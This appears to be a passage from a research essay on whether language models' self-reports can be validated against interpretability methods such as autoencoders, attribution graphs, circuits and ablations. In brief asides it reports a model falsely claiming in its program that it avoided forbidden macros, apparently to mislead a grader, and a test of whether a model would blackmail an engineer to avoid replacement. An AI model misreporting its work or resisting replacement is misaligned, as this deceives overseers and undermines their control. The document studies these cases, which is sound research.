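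Better reconstruction also does not always make descriptions more useful. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found that early in training, descriptions of Qwen3-8B's activations became better at revealing the period in which a book was written, but then became worse while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding claims that a judge could verify made the descriptions more accurate, but only when done briefly near the end of training, and over a longer period the verbaliser learned to write vague descriptions.

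In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) changed the reconstruction task so that the reconstructor models the whole range of activations that would fit a description, instead of predicting a single one. This limited the growth of invented claims in three families of open models. It may make descriptions more trustworthy in general, but a particular claim about what a state does would still need its own test.

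### Why agreement confirms less than it seems to

If researchers trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on its own attribution graphs until it said that it had added 36 and 59 by estimating the total and working out the last digit, its self-report would no longer conflict with the circuit. But the agreement would be poor evidence that the circuit was right, because the researchers would have used the circuit to teach the model what to say.

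A simple calculation shows what is lost. Suppose a claim about a model is as likely to be true as false, and an interpretability tool judges such claims correctly 80 per cent of the time. If the tool supports the claim, its probability rises to 0.8. If an independent self-report of the same reliability also supports it, the probability rises to

(0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) ≈ 0.94

But if the model has learned to reproduce the tool's output, its report will agree with the claim just as often when the tool is wrong as when it is right, so the probability that the claim is true stays at 0.8.

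Most trained reports fall between these extremes. A model that answers a question it did not see in training may be drawing on its own activations, and it need not repeat every mistake in its training data. On one of Li and colleagues' measures, the trained model's descriptions predicted when features would be active slightly better than the original labels did, probably because training averaged out some random errors. Averaging would not remove a mistake shared by all the labels. For example, if the labels describe the texts in which a feature is active but never the feature's later effects, a model trained on them will leave out those effects too.

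How much independence a report loses therefore depends on where its correct answers came from. Experiments can check the answers to Li and colleagues' questions about swapped activations and removed hints. If the model correctly predicts the result of a new experiment, this shows that it is a good predictor, but not that the researchers' interpretation of the experiment is correct.

Introspection adapters lose less independence because the researchers know which habit they planted, and anyone can confirm it by watching the model's behaviour. When an adapter reveals a habit in a model that wasn't used to train it, that is evidence that the method works.

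In natural language autoencoders, the reconstructor is a poor check on the verbaliser's descriptions because the two were trained together. A different method can be a better check. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 worked out that a sum came to 491, but researchers had rigged its calculator to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had used its earlier answer, and an attribution graph showed that this answer had a stronger influence than the calculator's. The graph did not come from the autoencoder's training, so its agreement adds support for the descriptions.

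Even a true description may reveal little about the model beyond what it was reading. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that, on some tasks, descriptions of activations added nothing to what the verbaliser could work out from the original text. But when Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to guess a writer's native language, a blogger's age and the period of a book, it usually did better from descriptions of its own activations than from the texts. The activations seem to have held information that the model could not report when asked directly.

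### Self-report or instrument reading?

An introspection adapter comes closest to producing a self-report, because the model that has the habit also describes it, with only a small addition to prompt the description. A natural language autoencoder is further from a self-report. It uses a separate copy of the model to describe a single list of numbers, so the original model does not describe itself.

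In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note that such external explainers do not generally count as introspection, but the boundary is blurry because many start as copies of the model they explain. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the method to asking the model a follow-up question, and their reasons favour calling it an instrument. A model that answers a follow-up question can reread the conversation and draw new conclusions, and it might also lie. The verbaliser receives only one activation, and they hope its training will make it report honestly even if the original model would not.

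It seems best, then, to treat the descriptions as instrument readings and trust them only as far as tests of the instrument justify. Calling them the model's own testimony would give them more authority than the evidence supports. But the instrument is itself a language model that learned to describe activations partly by imitating another model's guesses, so its readings can include plausible but invented claims, just as ordinary self-explanations can.

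The readings also describe states more than reasons. *Would this change your answer?* examined cases where changing something in a prompt had changed a model's behaviour. The autoencoder's descriptions explicitly stated this causal link in only 0.6 per cent of these cases. They often mentioned both the relevant concept and the behaviour, but left the reader to infer the connection. Neither the descriptions nor two other tools for reading activations improved predictions of which prompt changes would affect behaviour, compared with reading the transcript alone.

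If a model does not mention a test unprompted while solving a coding problem, but a reading of its internal states suggests that it recognised one, the model has left something out rather than contradicted the reading. The omission matters if the recognition changed the model's behaviour.

A clearer conflict occurred during the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The task forbade macros, but the model used one and wrote in its program that it had not. The program shows that this statement was false. According to the autoencoder's descriptions, the statement was meant to mislead whoever graded the task. That motive is plausible but needs separate evidence, because a false statement can also be a mistake.

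A model's own words are sometimes better evidence than an autoencoder's descriptions of its internal states. In a test of whether Claude Opus 4.6 would blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced, the descriptions mentioned awareness of the test less often than the model itself did. The researchers had sampled only 50 tokens from responses of several thousand, and even the descriptions of tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion often did not mention it. So if a model says it suspects a test and the descriptions don't mention this, their silence is little reason to doubt the model.

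### Checking a trained report

Barez and colleagues call self-reports "relatively weak evidence" and recommend several ways to validate them. The most direct is to intervene on the feature or fact the model reports using and check whether its answer changes accordingly.

They also recommend comparing the report with the results of other interpretability methods. If the model was trained to produce the report, the other method must not be the one that supplied the training data, because the training will then account for some of the agreement.

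Researchers can also ask the same question several times, in different words. Contradictory answers are a warning sign, but consistent ones are weaker evidence, since a model that has learned to describe the school method of addition could give that description every time, even if it adds in another way. Finally, researchers can compare the model's stated confidence with how often its explanations match what other methods find.

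Šekrst and Geld propose a similar standard for natural language autoencoders. They would separate the words that identify a state from those that say what it does, and treat the words about what it does as a hypothesis until an intervention supports them. Researchers could edit these explanatory words and see whether the reconstruction changes. If the reconstruction stays the same, its score doesn't support those words. If it changes, researchers can add the difference between the two reconstructions to the model's activations, as in the rabbit experiment, and test whether the model behaves as the edited description predicts.

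They would also publish how often the method gets checkable facts wrong, and assume that it is wrong at least as often about the model's reasoning. The amount of checking should depend on how serious a mistake would be. An unconfirmed description may be good enough to help a researcher decide where to look next, but not to conclude that a model is deceptive. It also cannot rule deception out, since Barez and colleagues warn that a self-report alone cannot establish that a model has no hidden objective.

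## How far the mechanistic account can be trusted

When a self-report conflicts with a circuit, this counts against the report only if the circuit is an accurate account of the mechanism. Researchers who test reports against circuits therefore need to know whether an inaccurate account could pass their tests, and how much of the mechanism their methods could miss.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

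Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, asked whether the usual tests of a mechanistic explanation rule out all but one. They used networks small enough for a computer to search almost exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1. An explanation consisted of the simpler logical operations the network combines to do this and the neurons that carry them out.

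Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, as Lindsey and colleagues did for the sum 36+59. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible circuit in a network by removing everything else and checking whether the circuit still computed XOR without error. Eighty-five circuits did. For each of these circuits, the researchers then looked for ways to assign a logical operation to every neuron that fitted the neurons' activations, and found about 536 on average.

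Researchers can also start with an algorithm and look for it in the network, as in the carry test. Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and searched for groups of neurons that matched their intermediate steps. They counted a match only if swapping activations always had the effect the algorithm predicted. They found 159 matches, including some for each algorithm. In total, 45,702 explanations of this one network passed the tests, and Méloux and colleagues consider most of them incompatible.

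A second network of the same size shows how one circuit can have so many interpretations. One of its neurons has three levels of activity, depending on whether neither, one or both of the network's inputs are 1. To treat the neuron as a logical operation, a researcher has to choose a level above which it counts as "on". The neuron computes NAND (1 unless both inputs are 1) if that threshold is low, and NOR (1 only if both inputs are 0) if it is higher. The neuron is NAND in 12 of the circuit's 24 interpretations and NOR in the other 12.

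Both labels correctly describe a neuron with three levels of activity, so they conflict only if each is meant as a complete account of what the neuron does. Méloux and colleagues call two explanations incompatible if they give different algorithms for the same behaviour, or place the same algorithm in different neurons. Two explanations can meet this definition and still both be true, so the total of 45,702 probably overstates the number of real contradictions.

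Méloux and colleagues kept the behaviour, the kind of explanation and the tests the same throughout, so we can't reconcile the 45,702 explanations by saying that they answer different questions or describe different levels. A researcher who had found just one of them would have had a perfect score and no sign that there were others.

The problem of multiple interpretations got worse as the networks grew. When Méloux and colleagues increased the width of the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for algorithms from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the numbers, perhaps because it left less spare capacity, but not to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few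 layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked.

All these networks are tiny compared with a language model, where nobody could check every circuit. Méloux and colleagues reply that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why. There is also some evidence that it persists. *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) cites a study by Chen and colleagues from the same year, which found that several circuits with little overlap can support the same task.

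Méloux and colleagues take seriously the view that an explanation need not be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the network. Prediction and control may be enough for an engineer, but they are not enough for judging a self-report. If one successful account includes the step the model reported and another leaves it out, the verdict on the report depends on which account the researchers happened to find.

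### Mappings that fit almost any algorithm

The result of a test like the one for carrying also depends on the mapping between the algorithm and the network. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, almost any algorithm for a task will match almost any network that performs it. The proof assumes, among other things, that each layer preserves all the information about the input and that, for every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that produces it.

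A flexible enough mapping can carry out the algorithm itself. The researcher uses the mapping to translate activations into a new set of numbers, swaps some of those numbers and translates the result back. If the activations identify the input exactly, the mapping can compute what the algorithm would output after the swap, then produce activations that make the network give that answer.

Sutter and colleagues showed that this can happen in practice with sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the right answer is "Juana". They tested an algorithm that uses the order of the names to choose between them. With a flexible mapping, untrained language models matched this algorithm on 100 per cent of the swaps, even though their internal connections were random and they could not do the task.

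Restricting the mapping to linear functions, which can rotate activations but not bend them, restored much of the test's value. In a model with 410 million parameters, linear mappings came close to a perfect score only after full training, and their scores rose roughly as the model's performance improved. Testing the mapping on new material also helps. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping scored poorly on the new names.

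A linear mapping will miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly, and Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible the mapping should be. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports, somewhat reassuringly, that nobody had yet found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained large language model.

Even linear mappings can produce false matches. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) invented a rule that no competent English speaker follows, in which masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, as in "The woman next to the counter are". They then found a linear mapping under which a language model seemed to use this rule. One direction in the model's activations separated masculine from feminine subjects, and another controlled whether the verb was singular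 or plural. The mapping joined these two directions, which the model does not normally connect, so that swapping the gender changed the verb. They call the result a parasite feature.

Researchers looked in Llama-3.1 8B for a variable that represents carrying in addition. The usual linear mappings did not find a convincing one. A slightly more flexible mapping was better at making the model add or drop a ten, as if it had changed a carry. But when the researchers removed the two directions that this mapping used, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. Nearly half of such sums need a carry, so if the model had relied on those directions, accuracy should have fallen much further, unless other parts of the model made up for the loss.

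The carry test described earlier therefore needs another step. If a researcher finds a state in Claude 3.5 Haiku that changes 95 to 85 as predicted, they should also remove that state and check whether the model starts making mistakes on sums that need a carry. Otherwise, they might confirm the model's claim that it carried the 1 because of a carry that the mapping had created.

### What circuits leave out

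Parasite features make a self-report look more accurate than it is. Gaps in a circuit can make it look less accurate, because a step the researchers missed looks the same as one that never happened.

Lindsey and colleagues found their attribution graphs satisfying for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples come from that quarter. For most prompts, then, there may be no good circuit to check a self-report against.

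Barez and colleagues explain in their survey of interpretability research that the method holds the attention patterns fixed, so even a successful graph cannot show why the model attended to one position in the text and not another. If the need to carry a digit in a sum partly affected where the model attended, the graph would not show that effect.

Barez and colleagues say that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in a behaviour. The part the circuit misses may matter most when the model makes a mistake, which is also when people are especially likely to ask the model for an explanation.

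In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) studied four circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, for sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Researchers had found one circuit by hand and the other three with algorithms. Zhang and colleagues replaced the activity outside each circuit with its average. The circuits then gave the same answer as the full model on 97.3 to 99.5 per cent of the prompts it got right, but on only 11.4 to 41.7 per cent of those it got wrong.

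The handmade circuit scored 0.956 out of 1 on a standard measure of faithfulness but reproduced only 15 per cent of GPT-2 small's errors. This failure barely affects the score because the model gets fewer than 1 per cent of these prompts wrong.

Zhang and colleagues then restored some of the attention heads that the handmade circuit leaves out. On a new set of prompts, the share of the model's errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14 to 75 per cent, while its agreement with the model on correct answers fell by less than half a percentage point. Comparable random additions raised the share of errors reproduced to between 17 and 41 per cent.

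Some of the restored heads carried information about the object in the sentence, such as a bone. When the researchers replaced that information with information about a snack, the circuit went back to giving the right name for 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced. If GPT-2 small could have explained itself and had said that the bone affected its answer, someone checking this claim against the handmade circuit might have called it false, even though it could well have been true.

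One circuit, for completing Python documentation, does not have this weakness and reproduced errors slightly more often than correct answers. When a model makes an error, the wrong answer also tends to lead by only a small margin, so a small disturbance can reverse it. When Zhang and colleagues compared errors with correct answers that led by the same margin, several gaps between the two shrank, but those for the sentences about giving remained.

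A circuit also depends on which prompts researchers use to find it, because most methods average over many prompts. Rai and colleagues gave one such method a mixture of sums and puzzles about which object is in which box. In Llama-3.1 8B, the circuit for sums scored −0.17 on the puzzles and the circuit for puzzles scored 0.12 on the sums, where a score of 1 would match the full model. Yet the mixture produced a single circuit that scored 0.92 on sums and 0.70 on puzzles. A circuit can therefore score well without representing a single mechanism.

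A circuit found for one version of a task may not work on another version. Rai and colleagues made variants of four tasks by changing features such as sentence structure or the number of people mentioned, and found a separate circuit for each variant. Both circuits worked on each other's prompts in only 43 of 136 pairs, while just one did in 86 pairs and neither did in 7. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

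A circuit for a whole task may be a poor guide to what happened on a particular prompt. An attribution graph avoids this problem because it describes the model's computation on only one prompt. For the same reason, the graph for 36+59 is weak evidence against a general claim such as "I usually carry the 1".

### Stricter standards for mechanistic claims

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, want explanations to do more than match a model's outputs. They call an explanation explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the model's activations, layer by layer, on a given range of inputs. For example, the explanation that a model adds 36 and 59 by carrying the one gives the right total, but it would fail this standard if the model's activations didn't match the steps of carrying.

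They also argue that every model has a unique "ur-explanation", an ideal account of its behaviour in terms of the structures it has learned. This is consistent with Méloux and colleagues, because there could be one true account even if current tests cannot identify it. But explanatory faithfulness would not always identify it either, because researchers still need a mapping to compare an algorithm's steps with activations, and the NAND and NOR labels fit the same neuron's activations equally well.

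Other qualities might help researchers choose between explanations that fit. Philosophers call these explanatory virtues, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi use them in a companion paper to assess interpretability methods. Simplicity did not single out one explanation in the experiments by Méloux and colleagues, who also doubt that an explanation should be rejected for using one more neuron than an entirely different one. Falsifiability, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi include in their definition of mechanistic interpretability, is more useful here. A falsifiable explanation rules out certain results, so researchers can test for those results and discard the explanation if they occur.

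In their survey, Barez and colleagues propose evaluating every mechanistic claim in five ways.

| Dimension | What researchers should check |
|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Whether the importance a method gives to each part matches the effect of changing that part |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour the identified parts account for |
| Stability | Whether the finding survives a new random seed, different settings or a reworded prompt |
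| Causal validity | Whether the parts are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour, and specific to it |
| Human interpretability | Whether the explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour or fix its errors |

For a dispute with a self-report, the most important of these are completeness and causal validity. Barez and colleagues measure two aspects of causal validity as

necessity = 1 − (performance without the parts / normal performance)

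sufficiency = performance with only those parts / normal performance

Researchers should check both sufficiency and necessity. In Llama-3.1 8B, changing the apparent carry could control the model's answer, but the carry's necessity is only 1 − 98.8/99.1, or about 0.003. The 85 XOR circuits all have perfect sufficiency, so that measure cannot distinguish between them. Testing for necessity might eliminate some, because the network may still work without them.

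Human interpretability is useful, but it indicates that an explanation is plausible more than that it is true. Barez and colleagues warn that the field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones, which is also the main complaint about self-reports. They acknowledge that their framework is resource-intensive to apply and that any pass mark would be somewhat arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues argue that a circuit should also reproduce the model's particular mistakes, though they consider this test necessary but not sufficient.

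### Refuting a report without a unique mechanism

Someone who trusts mechanisms over reports can accept all this and still argue that refuting a report doesn't require a unique explanation. If a model reports taking a certain step, and no account that survives testing includes that step, the report is false whichever of those accounts is correct.

The argument is valid, but it requires the true account to be among the survivors. For example, the 24 interpretations of one XOR circuit disagree about which neuron computes NAND and which computes NOR, but in all of them the first hidden layer computes both. A self-report from the network that this layer simply copied one of the inputs would contradict all 24. However, the network has 58 other working circuits, and some of their interpretations might include the copying step. Méloux and colleagues also did not look for circuit interpretations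 in which several neurons share one operation, so even agreement among all the interpretations they found would not be fully conclusive.

The argument is strongest when an experiment directly rules out the step the model claims to have taken. In the cosine problem, the value the model gave as the cosine changed whenever Lindsey and colleagues changed the user's suggested answer, which a real cosine would not do. Any acceptable account of the mechanism has to explain that result, so the model's claim to have calculated the cosine is false even if parts of the attribution graph are wrong.

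Researchers can refute the claim that the model's working was the only cause of its answer by showing that a hint affected the answer. To show that the working had no effect at all, they would have to search much more thoroughly.

The reply about carrying the 1 raises this harder problem, because the evidence against it is mainly that researchers have not found a carry. A short calculation shows how much this counts. Let p be the probability of a carry before the search, and d the chance that the search would find a carry if there was one. If the search never finds a carry that isn't there, then

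Pr(carry | none found) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)]

If p is 0.5 and a search finds no carry, the probability that there is one falls only to about 0.33 if the search would detect a carry half the time, but to about 0.05 if it would detect one 95 per cent of the time.

Nobody has measured d for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues were not looking for a carry, and one could be missing from their graph. The evidence is better for Llama-3.1 8B. Several teams have looked for a carry variable in that model, and it hardly uses the most successful candidate. So if Llama said it had carried the 1, there would be more reason to doubt it than there is to doubt Claude 3.5 Haiku.

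## Partial causes and overdetermination inside a model

When researchers removed the internal state that appeared to represent the carry in Llama-3.1 8B, the model's accuracy on sums hardly fell. Either the model did not rely on that state, or another part of the model took over. The same ambiguity arises when testing a model's stated reasons.

### How several causes can produce one answer

Both paths behind 36+59 are needed to produce the answer 95, so an explanation that names only one is true but partial. The simple test of removing a cause and seeing whether the output changes works here, because disrupting either path changed the answer.

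The test fails when another cause would have produced the same effect. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall, in which Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. If the rocks hit at the same time and either alone would have broken the bottle, the breakage is symmetrically overdetermined. Removing just one throw, whether Suzy's or Billy's, would not have saved the bottle, so a test that removes one throw at a time identifies neither as a cause.

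If Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first, Billy's passes through the place where the bottle was. This is called preemption. Only Suzy's throw breaks the bottle, but without it the bottle would still break, because Billy's rock would hit it.

Mueller writes that in cases of preemption, the removal test finds the main cause and misses only the backup. This is true if the backup compensates for only part of the loss when the main cause is removed. If it compensates for all of the loss, as Billy's rock does, the test misses the main cause too.

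### Keeping the backup as it was

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed a definition of actual causation to handle such cases. In a version that Halpern published in 2015, one event caused another if both happened and, with some other facts held as they actually were, the second would not have happened without the first. The cause must also have no unnecessary parts. The simple removal test is the special case in which we hold no other facts fixed.

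In the preemption case, we hold fixed the fact that Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we then remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw was a cause. Billy's throw was not a cause, because the bottle breaks with or without it, whichever actual facts we hold fixed.

When the rocks land together, Billy's rock hits the bottle, so we cannot hold fixed that it misses. The bottle survives only if we take away both throws, so the cause is the pair, and each throw is part of it. Earlier versions of the definition also let us change some other facts, within limits, and so they count each throw as a cause in its own right.

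Researchers can apply the same idea to a network. They record what a suspected backup does in a normal run, then remove the main cause and rerun the model while forcing the backup to repeat its recorded activity. *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares being able to rerun a model on the same input to having a time machine.

### Backup heads and self-repair

Researchers first noticed this kind of compensation in GPT-2 small, as it completed sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. For example, Mary and John go to a shop and John hands a drink to someone, so the missing name is "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022) found three attention heads, which they called name movers, that copy "Mary" to the output. When they replaced these heads' outputs with averages from sentences containing three unrelated names, the model's preference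 for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads had taken over the copying. They called the eight most influential of these other heads backup name movers.

Wang and colleagues suspected that this compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. But *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found similar compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout.

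Researchers gave a language model 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and replaced the output of one layer at a time with that layer's output on other prompts. When they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer could increase its contribution. Late neuron layers that normally lower the leading answer's score also lowered it less. These effects were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70 per cent of the score the answer had lost.

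Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, extended the work to single attention heads in several families of models reading ordinary text. They compared a head's direct effect, which is what it adds straight to the score of the correct next token, with what happened when they removed it:

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

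If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Repair was usually incomplete and varied widely from token to token. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head.

Some of this repair happens without backup components. Before a model scores the possible next tokens, it rescales its activations to a standard size. Removing a head tends to shrink them, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this rescaling alone makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they regard the figure as rough.

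They also ask whether a head is irrelevant or important when the model fully compensates for its removal. McGrath and colleagues raise a similar question about which component is responsible for an output, and suggest that Halpern's work may help answer it. Under Halpern's definition, the head is a cause if removing it changes the output once researchers stop the other parts from adjusting.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment of this kind on GPT-2 small in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. Removing the three name movers lowered the model's preference for the right name from 2.57 to 2.29. When they also froze the eight backups at their normal activity, the preference fell by a further 0.57. The simple removal test therefore showed only about a third of the total loss.

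### Were the backups waiting?

Despite their name, the backup heads in the experiment by Gong and colleagues were already contributing before the researchers removed the name movers. They added about 0.6 to the model's preference before the removal and about 1.7 after it.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that compensation comes from parts that were active all along. An example from Rushing and Nanda shows how this could work. Suppose one component adds 1 to a token's score, and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, so that together they add 0.3. Removing the first component also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by 0.3 rather than 1, even though no inactive component has switched on.

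Ahmad and colleagues tested this on four models that judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers turned this main signal down gradually and measured what later components contributed. They fitted the line

contribution = own + γ × dose

where "own" is the component's contribution when the main signal is neutral and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. The dose is 1 in the normal model, 0 when the signal favours neither verdict, and −1 when it has the value it would have for the opposite verdict. A part that switched on only after a failure would give a flat line followed by a rise. Instead, straight lines accounted for 65 to 91 per cent of the variation at doses the researchers had left out of the fit.

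Of 81 later components, 68 responded reliably to the main signal, and 52 of these, called counterweights, moved against it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten testable heads followed a straight line, and all seven were counterweights.

The four larger models were tested on only one task, so other tasks may involve backups that really are idle. An idle backup did not help cause the original answer, just as Billy's late rock did not break the bottle. But a complete explanation of how strongly the model favoured that answer has to include any counterweight, because it affected the strength of that preference.

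### Causes that single removals miss

Kim could treat overdetermination as rare because cases like two assassins firing at the same moment seldom occur. But Mueller points out that thousands of neurons in a network layer act at once, and some are likely to have similar effects. Researchers usually keep only the components whose removal changes the output by more than some threshold, so they may discard overlapping causes. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, the resulting circuits will be biased as well as incomplete.

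Mueller adds that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. He thinks causes in a network more often add up, so removing one takes away a measurable share of the effect. *Representation in large language models*, by contrast, calls overdetermination a ubiquitous feature of neural networks. Redundancy seems common, but it is harder to show that each of two causes would have been enough alone.

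*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single unit from a specially designed network hardly changed its predictions, because training had spread each feature over many units. The paper calls this "redundancy, not irrelevance" and recommends removing the direction in the activations that the units share instead.

Gong and colleagues proved that a perfectly idle backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component to any test that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Their own method measures how much a component's removal matters before and after they remove a known set of main causes:

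growth = size of effect with the main causes gone − size of effect with them present

In GPT-2 small, this measure ranked a documented backup head above another head about 94 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to about 40 per cent when the researchers first removed other heads whose removal did similar damage, so the result depended on which heads they removed. The measure also predicted which heads would repair other mechanisms, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.12.

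Redundancy may also explain why researchers find different circuits for the same behaviour. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), a method that prunes unnecessary connections keeps some redundant pathways and discards others, and small differences between sets of prompts can change which ones it keeps. Two circuits that seem to be competing explanations may therefore be partial explanations of the same mechanism. A self-report that described a discarded pathway would seem false when compared with the published circuit, even if it were true.

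In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) looked within small groups of neurons for separate subsets that could produce the same effect. Three models answered two-step questions, including one about *The Lion King* with the intermediate step "Simba" and the final answer "Scar". Copying the activity of 12 neurons from a question about the first step usually made the models prefer the intermediate answer. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group. Where the full group had this effect, two subsets with no neurons in common could each produce it alone for 3 of 10 questions in one model, 7 of 10 in another and 7 of 8 in the third.

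If disturbing either of the two subsets changes the answer, the model needed both undisturbed to say "Scar", so this result does not show that the subsets overdetermined the answer. To show overdetermination, researchers would have to find that the model still says "Scar" when they disturb either subset and leave the other intact.

Yavuz also found that removing neurons can exaggerate their causal role. Setting 12 neurons to zero weakened a small model's preference for the right capital city by 27 per cent. Replacing their values with those from other questions about capitals had almost no effect, because their activity was nearly the same on every question. These neurons were needed, but they do not explain why the model answered "Paris" rather than "Stockholm".

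### A worked example

A model answers a multiple-choice question many times, with and without a hint that the answer is A, and with and without its own working. The table gives invented figures for how often it answers A in each case.

| | With its working | Without its working |
|---|---|---|
| With the hint | 95% | 90% |
| Without the hint | 90% | 25% |

Removing the hint or the working alone lowers the rate by 5 points. Removing both lowers it by 70 points, but if the two effects were additive, the rate would fall by only 10.

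Researchers who ignored changes below 10 points would conclude that neither cause mattered. If they asked the question only once in each condition, they would usually get A every time. They would need roughly 430 answers in each condition to have a good chance of detecting the drop from 95 to 90 per cent, but about ten would be enough for the drop from 95 to 25.

One remedy is to measure a cause's effect with the other cause present and with it absent, then average the two. For the hint, that gives (5 + 65)/2 = 35 points, and the working gets the same score. But two causes that each added 35 points regardless of the other would also get that score, so the average doesn't show whether the causes are redundant.

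Suppose that both causes push the model towards A whenever they are present. If the model says "I chose A because of my working", its report is true but partial. It could also truthfully say that it would probably have chosen A without the hint. It would be wrong to say that the hint played no part. (By the probability measure described earlier, the two explanations also compete, provided the causes are independent, because learning about one makes the other less likely.)

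The percentages alone cannot establish that both causes were active. They would be the same if the hint normally determined the answer and the working affected it only when the hint was missing. In that case, the working would be like Billy's late rock, and the model's report would be false. To distinguish the two cases, researchers would have to look inside the model and check whether the working still pushed it towards A when the hint was also present.

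### How faithfulness tests go wrong

A removal test can make a true report look false. Without the hint, the working raises the rate at which the model answers A from 25 to 90 per cent. But if a researcher deletes the working and leaves the hint in place, the model still answers A 90 per cent of the time, so the working appears to have no effect.

The test can also pass a misleading report. In the earlier example, the model counted a job applicant's sex against her but cited only her lack of experience. Suppose either factor alone was enough for a rejection. If a researcher changes her sex in the application, the model still rejects her, so the report passes.

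Studies of hints partly avoid this problem. Cheah and colleagues note that some earlier tests count only cases in which the added text changed the answer. In those cases, an explanation that leaves out the text is incomplete. But the resulting figures do not measure how often models mention a hint that agrees with an answer they would have given anyway.

Cheah and colleagues also used this kind of test to train models. They rewarded a model for mentioning an inserted phrase that had changed its answer and for leaving out one that had not. The correlation between influence and mention rose from near zero to as much as 0.66. However, this reward discourages a model from mentioning redundant causes. In the invented example, adding the hint when the working is already there changes about 5 answers in 100, assuming it never turns the model away from A. For the other 95, the model would earn its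 reward by leaving the hint out. It would learn to report the causes that changed its answer, which is useful, but not every cause that contributed.

Testing each link in a chain of causes can also mislead. Mueller gives the example of a hiker who sees a falling boulder, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never fallen. Similarly, a hint might prompt a model to check its working, and the check might catch an error that the hint had introduced. In that case, the model would have reached the same answer without the hint.

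### What joint interventions add and what they cost

For one hint and one piece of working, researchers need only the four conditions in the table. The two causes are hard to separate because the hint may have shaped the working. To separate them, researchers can delete the hint but keep the working word for word, then compare the result with what happens when the model writes new working without the hint.

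Mueller also recommends adding causes where they are absent. In the invented example, adding one cause when neither is present raises the rate from 25 to 90 per cent, so a cause that is barely detectable by removing it alone becomes obvious. This shows what the cause can do alone, but not whether it was active in the original run.

The number of combinations inside a network soon becomes too large to test. Yavuz could test every subset of 12 neurons, but the circuit that Wang and colleagues described has 26 attention heads, which form about 67 million subsets. Their standard of completeness requires the circuit and the full model to behave alike whichever of those heads researchers remove. The circuit appeared to meet this standard when they removed random subsets. When they searched for the worst cases, however, they found subsets for which the two differed by up to 87 per cent of the model's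 original preference for the right name.

Gong and colleagues' method needs much less computation. For the 141 heads they considered as possible backups, it takes 284 evaluations of the model on the test prompts. But researchers have to know the main causes before they start. If two unknown causes are equally strong and each hides the other, the method has no obvious starting point.

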